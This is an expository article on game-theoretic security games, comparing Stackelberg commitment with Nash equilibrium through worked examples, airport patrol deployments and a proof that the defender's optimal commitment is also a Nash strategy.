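# Committing to a randomized defence: Stackelberg and Nash strategies in security games and in jailbreak defence

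## Security games, randomized strategies and moving first

A security game is a mathematical model of a conflict between a defender, who has too few guards or inspections to protect everything, and an attacker, who picks one target to hit. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues introduced this class of games in 2009, in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*, with airport police and air marshals in mind. The defender usually does best to randomize. She can keep the odds of protecting each target secret, or she can fix them in advance and let the attacker know them. Anyone who randomizes a defence faces the questions of whether disclosing the odds helps and whether it should change the odds they pick. This includes companies that try to stop jailbreaks (inputs that get an AI model to give help its safeguards should refuse).

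### One patrol and three doors

Suppose a defender has one patrol and three doors to guard. The goods behind doors A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 1 to a thief, who tries one door. If the patrol is there, he gets nothing. Otherwise he takes the goods, and the defender loses the same amount.

If the patrol stands at A every night, the thief goes to B and takes 2. Rotating the patrol from A to B to C does no better against a thief who has watched for a few weeks, because he waits for a night when A is unguarded and takes 3. A more complicated timetable only takes him longer to learn. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009) describe the same weakness in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*. The police could not watch every road into the airport at all times, and an adversary could learn a regular timetable of checkpoints and plan around it.

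The remedy is to choose the door at random. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over actions, while a *pure strategy* is one action chosen with certainty. Each night the defender samples one action from the mixed strategy, called the *draw*. A thief who watches for a year can learn the probabilities, but he can't use them to determine where the patrol is tonight.

It matters which probabilities she uses. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010), in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, warn against two obvious choices. Equal odds waste patrols on unimportant targets. Odds weighted by each target's value are better, but they still leave out the attacker, who changes his plan once he knows the weights. The three doors show both problems:

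| Chance of a patrol at A, B, C | Thief's expected take at A | at B | at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 (equal) | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 (by value) | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 |

A *best response* is the action, or mixture of actions, that gives a player the highest payoff given what the other player does. The thief's best response to the first two policies is door A, which gives him 2 and 1.5 respectively. The third policy holds him to 1.2 even though it leaves C unguarded, and the defender cannot do better. To hold him below 1.2, she would have to guard A more than 60% of the time and B more than 40% of the time, which is more than one patrol can cover. The third policy is a *minimax strategy*, meaning that it makes the attacker's best attainable payoff as small as possible.

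A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, each of which is a best response to the other. Here the defender plays 0.6, 0.4 and 0, while the thief tries A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. The thief's probabilities favour B, the less valuable door, because in equilibrium guarding either door must be equally useful to the defender. Guarding A saves her 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 on average, and guarding B saves her 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so she has no reason to move the patrol.

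The door game is also *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one player gains the other loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in two-player zero-sum games, a player who publicly commits to her best mixed strategy does exactly as well as one who moves at the same time as her opponent. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer 2016) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors. It is foolish to announce Rock, but announcing that you will play each of the three with probability one third neither helps nor hurts you. Commitment can help only when the players' interests are not exactly opposed.

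### A game in which commitment pays

*Commitment* means binding oneself to a strategy before the other player chooses, in such a way that he knows it and believes it. The player who commits is the *leader* and the other is the *follower*. Conitzer shows what this can be worth with a small game. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and her payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Left | Right |
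|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Without commitment, she plays Up, which gives her 1 more than Down whichever column he picks. He can work that out, so he plays Left. Up and Left form the only Nash equilibrium, in which each player gets 1.

She would much rather he played Right, but he will do that only if he thinks Down is likely enough. If she can commit to Down, he plays Right and she gets 2. She does better still by committing to a mixture. If she plays Up with probability *p*, he gets *p* from Left and 1 − *p* from Right, so he strictly prefers Right as long as *p* is below one half. When he plays Right, she gets 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. She therefore wants *p* as close to one half as possible while staying below it. She gets 2.49 when *p* is 0.49 and 2.499 when it is 0.499, and her payoff approaches 2.5 as *p* approaches one half.

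The best mixed strategy to commit to is called the *Stackelberg strategy*, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in the 1930s studied markets in which one firm moves before another. To find it, one takes each of the follower's actions in turn, computes the leader's best mixture among those that make this action a best response, and keeps the mixture with the highest payoff. In the small game, the leader's highest payoff is 1 when the follower's best response is Left and 2.5 when it is Right.

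The half-and-half mixture is not a best response to Right, because once he has settled on Right she would prefer to play Up for certain and get 3. So the Stackelberg strategy of this game is not part of any Nash equilibrium, and she keeps her advantage only while she is bound to the mixture.

At exactly *p* = 1/2 the follower is indifferent. If he picks Right she gets 2.5, and if he picks Left she gets 0.5. The usual convention is that he breaks ties in the leader's favour, which gives a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*. This optimistic convention is used mainly to ensure that an optimum exists, since otherwise she could always improve a little by moving closer to 1/2. It also makes little difference to her payoff in most games. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, showed that the leader's possible payoffs form an interval that shrinks to a single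 value in *generic* games, roughly those without coincidences among the payoffs. In such games she can get as close as she likes to the optimistic payoff by moving slightly away from the tie.

The optimal strategy is less robust than its value. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) proved in *Pure or Unstable* that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the optimal commitment is either pure or leaves the follower indifferent between actions, one of which is worse for the leader. A leader who commits to *p* = 0.499 is safe against a perfectly rational follower, but a slightly careless follower may still play Left. It would be sensible for her to give up a little more and commit to *p* = 0.45, where she still gets 2.45 and the follower gets 0.55 from Right but only 0.45 from Left.

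### The security game defined

A security game extends the small game with targets, guards and some restrictions on the payoffs. The definition here follows *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011).

The attacker chooses one of *n* targets to attack, so each target is one of his pure strategies. The defender has a number of resources, such as patrols or marshals, and she assigns each to a *schedule*, a set of targets that one resource can cover at once. For an airport checkpoint, a schedule is a single road, while for an air marshal it is a tour of flights, in the simplest case one flight out and one back. Resources can differ in the schedules open to them. For example, a marshal in Los Angeles can only start on a flight that leaves from there. A game has the *subset property* if a resource that can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it.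 Checkpoints have this property because each covers only one road, but air marshals do not, because a marshal who flies out has to come back.

A pure strategy for the defender is one complete assignment of resources to schedules. A mixed strategy puts probabilities on these assignments, which gives every target a *coverage probability*, the chance that some resource protects it. If the defender chooses with equal odds between an assignment that covers targets 1 and 2 and another that covers targets 2 and 3, then targets 1, 2 and 3 have coverage probabilities of 0.5, 1 and 0.5.

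Each target comes with four payoffs. If the attacker hits it, the defender receives Dᶜ when a resource covers it and Dᵘ when none does, and the attacker receives Aᶜ or Aᵘ. With coverage probability *c*, their expected payoffs from an attack on that target are

- defender: *c* · Dᶜ + (1 − *c*) · Dᵘ
- attacker: *c* · Aᶜ + (1 − *c*) · Aᵘ

The defining assumption is that Dᶜ > Dᵘ and Aᵘ > Aᶜ at every target: covering the attacked target helps her and hurts him. Jain and colleagues give a target with these numbers:

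| | Covered | Uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | 5 | −20 |
| Attacker | −10 | 30 |

At coverage *c*, an attack here has an expected payoff of 30 − 40*c* for the attacker and 25*c* − 20 for the defender. At 75% coverage, the attacker's expected payoff is 0 and the defender's is −1.25.

Nothing else affects the payoffs, not even which patrol was at the attacked target or what the others were guarding. This strong simplification makes large problems manageable, because the defender can reason about one probability per target without listing every possible combination of patrols.

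The assumption doesn't restrict how the defender's payoffs relate to the attacker's, so a security game need not be zero-sum. Jain and colleagues point out that an attacker caught by the police may still value the publicity. Korzhyk and colleagues describe an attacker who switches from a sensitive, heavily guarded target to an unguarded one that the defender hardly cares about. Both players can be better off after the switch, so the defender can gain by influencing which target he attacks.

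Scheduling constraints can prevent the defender from steering the attacker. In *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018) note that ties are normal in security games, since an efficient defence tends to make several targets equally attractive. The defender then relies on a small shift in coverage to tip the attacker towards the target she prefers. In their example, she has one resource and four permitted schedules, and her strategy would yield −1/3 if the attacker broke ties in her favour. But the schedules link the targets' coverage so that no small shift makes the attacker strictly prefer the target she wants. She can secure only about −2/3 near that strategy, while a quite different mixture would secure close to −1/2.

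### Fixing, publishing, proving and revealing

Talk of "announcing" a random defence can run together four acts that have different effects.

The defender fixes the probabilities by settling on 0.6 and 0.4 and then letting a random device choose the door each evening, regardless of the guard's preference. The defender can do this in secret. Fixing the probabilities does not by itself inform the attacker, so it cannot change what he does, although he may eventually estimate them if he can watch the doors.

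She loses nothing by publishing the probabilities in the three-door game, because 0.6 and 0.4 hold the thief to 1.2 even when he knows them. But the published probabilities may be false. In the two-by-two game, a leader who announces half-and-half would rather play Up every time, and the follower knows it. Shah states in *CSC304 Lecture 7*, a set of university course slides, that the follower must know about the commitment and find it credible. Otherwise he plays Left, as before.

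The defender can give the attacker evidence that she keeps to the published odds by showing him a long record of patrols or by using an inspector he trusts. One night's patrol provides almost no evidence, because a guard at door A is compatible with nearly any odds. How precisely the attacker needs to know the odds depends on the game. In the two-by-two game, his reply changes between *p* = 0.49 and *p* = 0.51, and he would need thousands of observed draws to tell those two apart.

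Revealing the draw, unlike revealing only the odds, tells the thief where the patrol is tonight before he chooses a target. He then takes 2 from B when the patrol is at A and 3 from A when it is at B, an average of 2.4, which is twice what he could expect from knowing the odds alone. For the two-by-two game, Conitzer likewise distinguishes committing to a mixture from randomizing over which action to commit to. A leader who tosses a fair coin in front of the follower gets 1 when it lands on Up and 2 when it lands on Down. The average is 1.5, less than the 2 the leader would get by committing to Down.

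So commitment in this theory requires the defender to fix the odds and the attacker to know and believe them, while the draw stays hidden. The defender can publish the odds with proof, or the attacker can learn them through patient surveillance. The airport models relied on surveillance.

### Airports, air marshals and the doubt about surveillance

In August 2007 the Los Angeles airport police started using a program called ARMOR to place vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and later that year they also used it to assign bomb-sniffing dogs to terminals. Jain and colleagues report that its checkpoints had inspected 285,589 vehicles by January 2009. In October 2009 the US Federal Air Marshal Service put a related program, IRIS, into limited use on a much larger problem, with tens of thousands of flights a day. Both programs treat the defender as a Stackelberg leader, compute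 coverage probabilities and draw a schedule from them. Milind Tambe, one of the designers, told Airport Technology's *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport* that the police worried most about a car bomb and the surveillance that might come before it. In *Police behaving predictably*, Tambe also doubted that an attacker who stole the software and all its inputs could reproduce a schedule, and compared the task to matching a roll of 50 dice. The deployments show that security agencies found the model usable, but they are much weaker evidence that real attackers study the odds and respond as the model assumes.

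Korzhyk and colleagues raised this doubt, noting that surveillance is costly, that some measures are hard to see (air marshals travel undercover), and that an attacker may act without watching first. The two players then in effect move at the same time, and Nash equilibrium seems the better guide. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr add in *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability* that in practice it is hard to tell which case applies.

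The leader can do worse if she guesses wrongly whether the follower will observe her strategy. If she plays half-and-half in the two-by-two game, but the follower has seen nothing and expects Up, he plays Left and she gets 0.5, when Up would have given her 1. If she plays Up against a follower who does observe her strategy, she gets 1 when she could have had almost 2.5. In security games with the subset property, however, Korzhyk, Yin and their co-authors proved that the defender does not face this choice, because any strategy that is best to commit to is also a Nash equilibrium strategy.

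## When committing to a randomized strategy pays, in any two-player game

Outside security games, the best strategy to commit to can be far from any equilibrium strategy, as the two-by-two game showed. But von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that in any two-player game the leader's best mixed commitment gives her at least as much as any Nash equilibrium of the game without commitment, provided the follower breaks ties in her favour. They had circulated the result in their 2004 report.

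### Why the right mixture never costs the leader anything

The argument starts from any Nash equilibrium and has the leader commit to her own half of it.

1. The follower's half may mix several actions. Each of them must be a best response to her mixture, since otherwise he would drop it.
2. Her equilibrium payoff is the average of what those actions give her, weighted by his probabilities. At least one of them gives her the average or more.
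3. If he breaks ties in her favour, he picks that action, so she gets at least her equilibrium payoff.
4. She could also have committed to any other mixture, so her best commitment is at least as good as this one.

The game of Chicken is a useful test case. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or keep going. The leader picks the row and her payoff comes first:

| | Swerve | Keep going |
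|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Keep going** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

There are three Nash equilibria. In one, she keeps going and he swerves, which gives her 7. In another, he keeps going and she swerves, which gives her 2. In the third, each keeps going with probability one third, and she averages about 6.33 when he swerves and 1.33 when he keeps going, or about 4.67 overall. If she commits to keep going slightly more than a third of the time, he strictly prefers to swerve and she gets about 6.33. If she commits to keep going for certain, she gets 7.

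The theorem also covers *correlated equilibrium*. In this kind of equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player which action to take, and neither player can gain by disobeying. In Chicken, the mediator could choose with equal odds among the three outcomes other than a crash, which would give each driver 5 on average.

Two thirds of the time, the mediator tells the follower to swerve. The leader is then equally likely to swerve or keep going, and she averages 6.5. In the remaining third, he tells the follower to keep going, the leader swerves, and she gets 2. The follower obeys in each case because the advice is a best response to what the leader is then doing. The leader can therefore do without the mediator and commit to swerving or keeping going with equal probability. The follower swerves, and the leader gets 6.5. Commitment does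 at least as well as the mediator in any two-player game, because the leader's correlated payoff is an average over such cases and the best case is at least as good as the average.

Most of this no longer holds with three or more players, as von Stengel and Zamir also showed. After the leader commits, the others still play a game among themselves, and she has no general way to steer them to the outcome she wants.

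### Ties that the leader cannot break

Step 3 assumed that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. The leader can usually avoid relying on this assumption by changing her strategy slightly so that he is no longer indifferent, as she does in Chicken. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, explain when this works. A follower action is *inducible* if the leader can make it his only best response while giving up an arbitrarily small amount of her own payoff.

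An action can fail this test in two ways. The follower may have another action that gives him the same payoff whatever the leader does, so no mixed strategy of hers makes him prefer one to the other. Or the action may be weakly dominated, meaning that some alternative is never worse for him and sometimes better, so the action can be a best response only when it ties with that alternative.

Suppose Left and Right always give the follower the same payoff, while the leader gets 1 from Left and 0 from Right. She may then get anything between 0 and 1, and commitment doesn't help. For games like this, the theorem is that the top of the leader's payoff range under commitment is at least as high as the top of her equilibrium range, and likewise for the bottom. In generic games, her range under commitment is a single value, so the simpler statement holds without any assumption about ties.

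A leader who relies on the exact tie usually loses a lot if the follower breaks it against her. Bulinski and colleagues held the follower's payoffs fixed and drew the leader's at random between −*W* and *W*. For large *W*, the probability that her optimum is mixed and that she loses at most Δ from a hostile tie-break is at most of order Δ/*W*.

### Pure commitments

The guarantee does not extend to a leader who can commit only to pure strategies. In matching pennies, the leader and the follower each show a coin. The leader wins 1 from the follower if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In equilibrium, both show Heads with probability 1/2, and the leader gets 0 on average. If the leader commits to Heads, the follower shows Tails and the leader loses 1 every time.

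Pure commitment is safe when the game has a pure Nash equilibrium that she would be content with, because she can commit to her part of it. But she cannot expect to beat every equilibrium this way and stop there. Leonardos and Melolidakis proved that if the optimal commitment in a non-degenerate game is pure, then it forms a Nash equilibrium together with the follower's reply. (A game is *non-degenerate* if no mixed strategy has more pure best replies than the number of actions it mixes.)

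Suppose she commits to one row and he has a single best reply, but another row would give her a higher payoff against that reply. She can then move a little probability to the other row without changing his reply. This raises her payoff, so the pure commitment was not optimal. This is why committing to Down was not optimal in the two-by-two game.

So in a non-degenerate game, if the leader's best commitment gives her more than every equilibrium does, that commitment must be randomized. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) has a related result for games in which an informed sender tries to influence a receiver. Generically, commitment has no value to the sender exactly when randomization has none, although one can be very valuable when the other has little value.

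### Why commitment gains nothing in a zero-sum game

To see why mixed commitment gains the leader nothing in a zero-sum game, write *u* for her expected payoff, so that the follower gets −*u*, and compare two orders of play:

- If she commits first, he picks the reply that is worst for her, and she gets the maximum over her mixtures of the minimum over his replies, or max min *u*.
- If he commits first, she picks her best reply, and she gets the minimum over his mixtures of the maximum over her replies, or min max *u*.

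Seeing the other player's mixture cannot hurt the player who sees it, so her payoff when neither player sees the other's lies between these two numbers. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the two numbers are equal, so all three payoffs are the same.

Leonardos and Melolidakis show that this equality extends beyond zero-sum games to *weakly unilaterally competitive* games, where a player who changes strategy to her own benefit never benefits the other. But it can fail in games that merely have the same best responses as a zero-sum game.

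Suppose that in matching pennies a sponsor pays the leader an extra 4 whenever the follower shows Tails. Her own choice of coin can't affect this bonus, so her best responses are the same as before. In equilibrium both players still show Heads half the time, so she gets the bonus half the time and her average payoff is 2. If she instead commits to showing Heads with probability just over one half, the follower always shows Tails, because he wants the coins to differ, and she gets almost 4 on average. The value of commitment therefore depends not only on the players' best responses, which determine the Nash equilibrium, but also on how much the leader cares which action the follower takes.

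### Where the gain comes from

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. When the leader commits to a strategy, only the follower's has to be a best response. The leader may therefore choose a strategy that she would want to abandon once she knew the follower's reply, and she accepts this because her commitment changes his reply.

In the two-by-two game, the leader gains 2 in either row when the follower switches from Left to Right. To induce the switch, she has to play Down half the time, which gives her 0.5 less than playing Up against Right would. Her payoff therefore rises from 1 to 2.5.

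Some of the leader's gain comes from the follower, whose payoff falls from 1 to 0.5. In other games, both players can gain. In the usual version of the Traveler's Dilemma, two travellers each claim between 2 and 100 for identical lost suitcases. The airline pays both of them the lower claim, plus 2 for whoever made it and minus 2 for the other. Each wants to undercut the other slightly, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 2. If one traveller commits to 100, the other's best reply is 99, so the leader gets 97 and the follower 101, instead of 2 each. Leonardos and Melolidakis find that the best mixed commitment gives the two equal payoffs, and that the outcome is very close to the jointly best one and to how people play in experiments.

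Commitment can benefit both players even in a direct contest. In the lottery version of the Colonel Blotto game, two players divide their budgets among battlefields, and a player's chance of winning a battlefield rises with their share of the resources there. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (2024) includes an example in which the leader's optimal commitment also raises the follower's payoff. It also gives the exact conditions under which commitment makes no difference to the outcome.

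### How large the gain can be

Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer (2014), in *On the value of commitment*, introduced three ratios to measure what commitment is worth to the leader. The figures are for the two-by-two game:

- The *value of pure commitment* is her payoff from the best pure commitment divided by her payoff without commitment, here 2/1 = 2.
- The *value of mixed commitment* is her payoff from the best mixed commitment divided by her payoff without commitment, here 2.5/1 = 2.5.
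- The *mixed-to-pure ratio* is her payoff from the best mixed commitment divided by her payoff from the best pure one, here 2.5/2 = 1.25.

For a whole class of games, each value is the largest that the ratio can reach, or approach, within the class.

The payoff without commitment is ambiguous when a game has several equilibria. In Chicken, the ratio of the leader's payoff with commitment to her payoff without it is 7/7 = 1 if she would otherwise get her best equilibrium, but 7/2 = 3.5 if she would get her worst. In *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games*, Letchford (2013) therefore fixes a solution concept first. The most demanding one he uses is iterated strict dominance, which applies only when repeatedly ruling out actions that are worse than some alternative, whatever the other player does, leaves a single outcome. A high ratio in such a game can't be due to picking an unfavourable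 equilibrium, because there is only one.

Even with that restriction, the ratios have no upper limit. Letchford proves this with two small games that differ in a single number, written here as *d*, while ε is a small positive number:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | ε, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | *d*, 1 |

As long as *d* is below 1, Up is better for the leader whichever column the follower picks. He therefore plays Left, and she gets ε. If she commits to Down, he plays Right and she gets *d*. If she mixes the two rows almost equally, with slightly more weight on Down, he still plays Right and she gets close to (1 + *d*)/2. The first game has *d* = 1 − ε and the second has *d* = 2ε. With ε = 0.01, the leader's payoffs and the three ratios are:

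| | No commitment | Pure | Mixed | Value of pure | Value of mixed | Mixed-to-pure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 99 | 99.5 | 1.005 |
| *d* = 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 2 | 51 | 25.5 |

As ε approaches zero, the value of pure commitment in the first game grows without bound, and nearly all of the gain comes from being able to commit at all. The mixed-to-pure ratio in the second game also grows without bound, and a leader who could not randomize would miss almost all of the benefit of commitment. These ratios are unbounded within security games too.

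In some classes of games, the benefit of commitment is limited. Letchford considers *n* drivers who each choose a route through a road network, where the delay on a road is proportional to the number of drivers using it. Payoffs here are costs, so the ratio is the leader's cost without commitment divided by her cost with it. It can reach *n* but never exceed it. No commitment can get the leader to her destination faster than her best route would on empty roads. Without commitment, she can still take that route, and at worst all *n* drivers use every part of it, which multiplies her delay by *n*.

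These ratios describe the most extreme game in each class, so they are a poor guide to a typical one. They also change when a constant is added to the leader's payoffs. Adding 10 to the leader's payoff in every cell of the two-by-two game gives neither player a reason to act differently, but it lowers the value of mixed commitment from 2.5 to 12.5/11, or about 1.14. In the first of Letchford's games, with ε = 0.01, adding 1 in every cell lowers the ratio from 99.5 to just under 2. The definitions assume payoffs of zero or more, so they cannot be applied directly to a defender who counts her losses as negative numbers.

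The difference between the two payoffs avoids this problem. It is 1.5 in the two-by-two game with or without the extra 10. It depends on the unit of measurement, but that is often an advantage, because a defender who measures losses in money or successful attacks wants to know how much loss commitment would prevent. Letchford's first game remains extreme by this measure, since commitment gains the leader 0.985 on a scale from 0 to 1. A rise from 0.001 to 0.1 on the same scale has a ratio of 100 but is a gain of only 0.099.

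### Computing the best commitment

The search for the Stackelberg strategy takes the follower's actions one at a time. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 that each step is a *linear program*, which maximizes a weighted sum of variables subject to linear constraints. Computers can solve large ones quickly. Let *pᵢ* be the probability that the leader plays action *i*, and let *L(i, j)* and *F(i, j)* be the leader's and follower's payoffs when he replies with *j*. The program for action *j* is:

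- maximize Σᵢ *pᵢ* · *L(i, j)*
- subject to Σᵢ *pᵢ* · [*F(i, j)* − *F(i, k)*] ≥ 0 for every other follower action *k*
- with Σᵢ *pᵢ* = 1 and every *pᵢ* ≥ 0.

The first line is her expected payoff if he plays *j*. The second requires *j* to be a best response for him, with ties allowed. If no mixture satisfies the constraints, *j* is never a best response, so she can ignore it.

In Chicken, let *q* be the probability that she keeps going. His expected payoff is 6 − 4*q* if he swerves and 7 − 7*q* if he keeps going, so he is willing to swerve when *q* is at least one third and to keep going when *q* is at most one third. If he swerves, her payoff is 6 + *q*, which is at most 7, at *q* = 1. If he keeps going, her payoff is 2 − 2*q*, which is at most 2, at *q* = 0. She therefore commits to keep going, because 7 is the higher payoff.

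Trying out a grid of mixtures would be far slower. A leader with ten actions who considers only whole percentages has more than four trillion mixtures to check. Finding a Nash equilibrium is also harder in general. Conitzer notes that the problem is complete for a complexity class called PPAD, which computer scientists generally take as a reason to give up on finding an efficient algorithm. Commitment makes the problem easier because the leader only has to keep track of the follower's best response, instead of finding two strategies that are best responses to each other.

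The separate programs can be merged into one. Conitzer points out that the merged program is the one for finding the leader's best correlated equilibrium, without the leader's obedience constraints. Removing constraints can't lower a maximum, so this gives a second proof that commitment is at least as good for the leader as any correlated equilibrium.

### A different game or a different solution

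A game with commitment can be described as another game, in which the leader moves first and her possible moves are all the mixtures. Working backwards from the follower's reply gives this game's ordinary equilibrium, which is the Stackelberg strategy. Conitzer accepts this description but argues that it hides too much to replace the separate concept. The new game has infinitely many first moves, so nobody can write it out in full or store it in a computer, and nothing in its structure suggests the linear programs. The description also obscures how Stackelberg and Nash strategies both generalize the minimax solution of zero-sum games, in different directions.

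He adds that one could dismiss correlated equilibrium in the same way, as the Nash equilibrium of a game with a mediator, yet game theorists commonly treat it as a separate concept. His argument is about convenience, and on those terms it is convincing, because comparing two solutions of one security game is much easier than comparing solutions of two different games. The longer description is still useful because it makes explicit that the follower sees the leader's mixture before moving and that the leader cannot take it back.

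## Why the defender's best strategy is the same with and without commitment

In a security game with the subset property, each of the defender's Stackelberg strategies is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. Zhengyu Yin, Dmytro Korzhyk, Christopher Kiekintveld, Vincent Conitzer and Milind Tambe proved this in 2010, and Korzhyk and colleagues published an extended version in 2011. The leader in the two-by-two game, by contrast, had to commit to a mixture that she would never play in equilibrium.

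The proof uses zero-sum games, in which a player's minimax, Nash and Stackelberg strategies are all the same. It matches every security game with a zero-sum game in which the defender has the same equilibrium strategies. Her Nash strategies are therefore her minimax strategies, whatever schedules her patrols have to follow. The proof needs the subset property only for the last step, which links Stackelberg strategies to minimax ones.

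### A game with three targets

Korzhyk and colleagues use a small game to show why the result is not obvious. The defender has one patrol, which can cover any one of three targets:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defender, covered** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Defender, uncovered** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Attacker, covered** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Attacker, uncovered** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The attacker cares only about getting away, so the three targets are equally attractive to him. The defender gains more from catching him at target 3 than at target 1.

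If the defender covers each target with probability 1/3, the attacker's expected payoff is 2/3 wherever he attacks. Any other split leaves some target covered with probability less than 1/3, and he can get more than 2/3 by attacking it. Equal coverage is therefore the defender's only minimax strategy.

The defender's best commitment is also part of a Nash equilibrium, in which the attacker attacks the three targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. He is willing to mix because his expected payoff is 2/3 at each target. The defender is willing to mix too, because the patrol adds 6/11 to her expected payoff at whichever target she puts it (6/11 × 1 = 3/11 × 2 = 2/11 × 3).

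In a zero-sum game, the defender protects her own payoff by limiting the attacker's. In this game, the two aims require different coverage. Her best guarantee is 6/11 wherever he attacks, which she gets by covering the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. (His equilibrium mixture has the same numbers, because both mixtures have to even out her rewards of 1, 2 and 3.) But he would then attack target 3, where he gets 9/11 instead of the 2/3 he gets in equilibrium.

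This game is also not *strategically zero-sum*. A game is strategically zero-sum if it can be made zero-sum by two kinds of change, neither of which gives either player a reason to act differently. One is to multiply all of a player's payoffs by a positive number. The other is to add a bonus that depends only on what the other player does, like the sponsor's payment in matching pennies. Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial proved in 1978 that a game is strategically zero-sum exactly when there are positive numbers *u* and *v* for which *u* times one player's payoff plus *v* times the other's is, in every cell, the sum of a number that depends only on the row and a number that depends only on the column.

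In the three-target game, with *u* for the defender and *v* for the attacker, the combined payoffs are:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cover 1** | *u* | *v* | *v* |
| **Cover 2** | *v* | 2*u* | *v* |
| **Cover 3** | *v* | *v* | 3*u* |

If every cell is a row number plus a column number, then in any block of two rows and two columns, the two diagonals have the same sum. In the first two rows, columns 1 and 3 give *u* + *v* = *v* + *v*, so *u* = *v*. Columns 2 and 3 give *v* + *v* = *v* + 2*u*, so *v* = 2*u*. Both can hold only if *u* is zero, which the condition rules out. Changing the payoffs in these ways is not enough, so the proof must also change the attacker's probabilities.

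### Reweighting the attack

A player's *stake* at a target is the difference that coverage makes to that player's payoff if the target is attacked. At target *i*, the defender's stake is *dᵢ* = Dᶜᵢ − Dᵘᵢ and the attacker's is *aᵢ* = Aᵘᵢ − Aᶜᵢ. Both are positive in a security game. In the three-target game, the defender's stakes are 1, 2 and 3, and the attacker's stake is 1 at every target.

If we keep the attacker's payoffs and replace the defender's with the negatives of his, the game becomes zero-sum and her stake at each target changes from *dᵢ* to *aᵢ*. In the example, she then loses 1 if he gets away and nothing if she catches him, so she no longer cares at which target that happens. If he kept his old mixture of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, she would send every patrol to target 1.

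His probabilities can make up for this change. If he attacks target *i* with probability *qᵢ* in the original game, let him attack it in the zero-sum game with probability

*q̄ᵢ* = λ · *qᵢ* · *dᵢ* / *aᵢ*

where λ is the positive number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In the example, multiplying 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 by 1, 2 and 3 gives 6/11 three times, and rescaling gives 1/3 for each target.

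A pair of strategies is an equilibrium of the original game exactly when the same defence and the reweighted attack form an equilibrium of the zero-sum game. To see this, check each player in turn:

- **The attacker.** His payoffs are the same in both games. Reweighting changes how often he attacks each target but never adds or removes one. If all the targets he attacks are best responses to her coverage, then so is any mixture of them.
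- **The defender.** Suppose she considers switching from coverage *c′* to coverage *c*. In the original game, she gains Σᵢ *qᵢ* (*cᵢ* − *c′ᵢ*) *dᵢ*. In the zero-sum game, she gains Σᵢ *q̄ᵢ* (*cᵢ* − *c′ᵢ*) *aᵢ*. Substituting the formula for *q̄ᵢ* cancels *aᵢ* and leaves λ times her gain in the original game. Since λ is positive, the switch pays in one game exactly when it pays in the other.

Multiplying each *q̄ᵢ* by *aᵢ* / *dᵢ* and rescaling recovers the original attack, so the equilibria of the two games correspond one to one. The argument does not depend on the schedules, because the defender has the same assignments available in both games.

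The argument depends on coverage affecting both players' payoffs through a single probability at each target. Protection need not be perfect. In *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who either stays at home or chooses a route past sensors that may miss him. As long as he takes only one route, both players' payoffs at a given target depend on his chance of arriving undetected, and the reweighting still works. They also prove that if the ratio *dᵢ* / *aᵢ* is the same at every target, the game is strategically zero-sum, so the attack needs no reweighting. The three-target game does not meet this condition, because its ratios are 1, 2 and 3.

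### The defender's Nash strategies are her minimax strategies

Let *E*(*c*) be the highest payoff the attacker can get when the defender plays coverage *c*, and let *E\** be the lowest value of *E*(*c*) the defender can achieve. A minimax strategy is a coverage *c* with *E*(*c*) = *E\**.

For any Nash equilibrium of the security game, reweighting the attack probabilities gives an equilibrium of the zero-sum game with the same defender strategy. That strategy is therefore minimax in the zero-sum game. It is also minimax in the security game, because whether a strategy is minimax depends only on the attacker's payoffs, which are the same in both games.

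Conversely, any minimax strategy for the defender is part of some equilibrium of the zero-sum game, and undoing the reweighting turns this into an equilibrium of the security game. The defender's Nash strategies are therefore the same as her minimax strategies, and the attacker gets *E\** in every Nash equilibrium.

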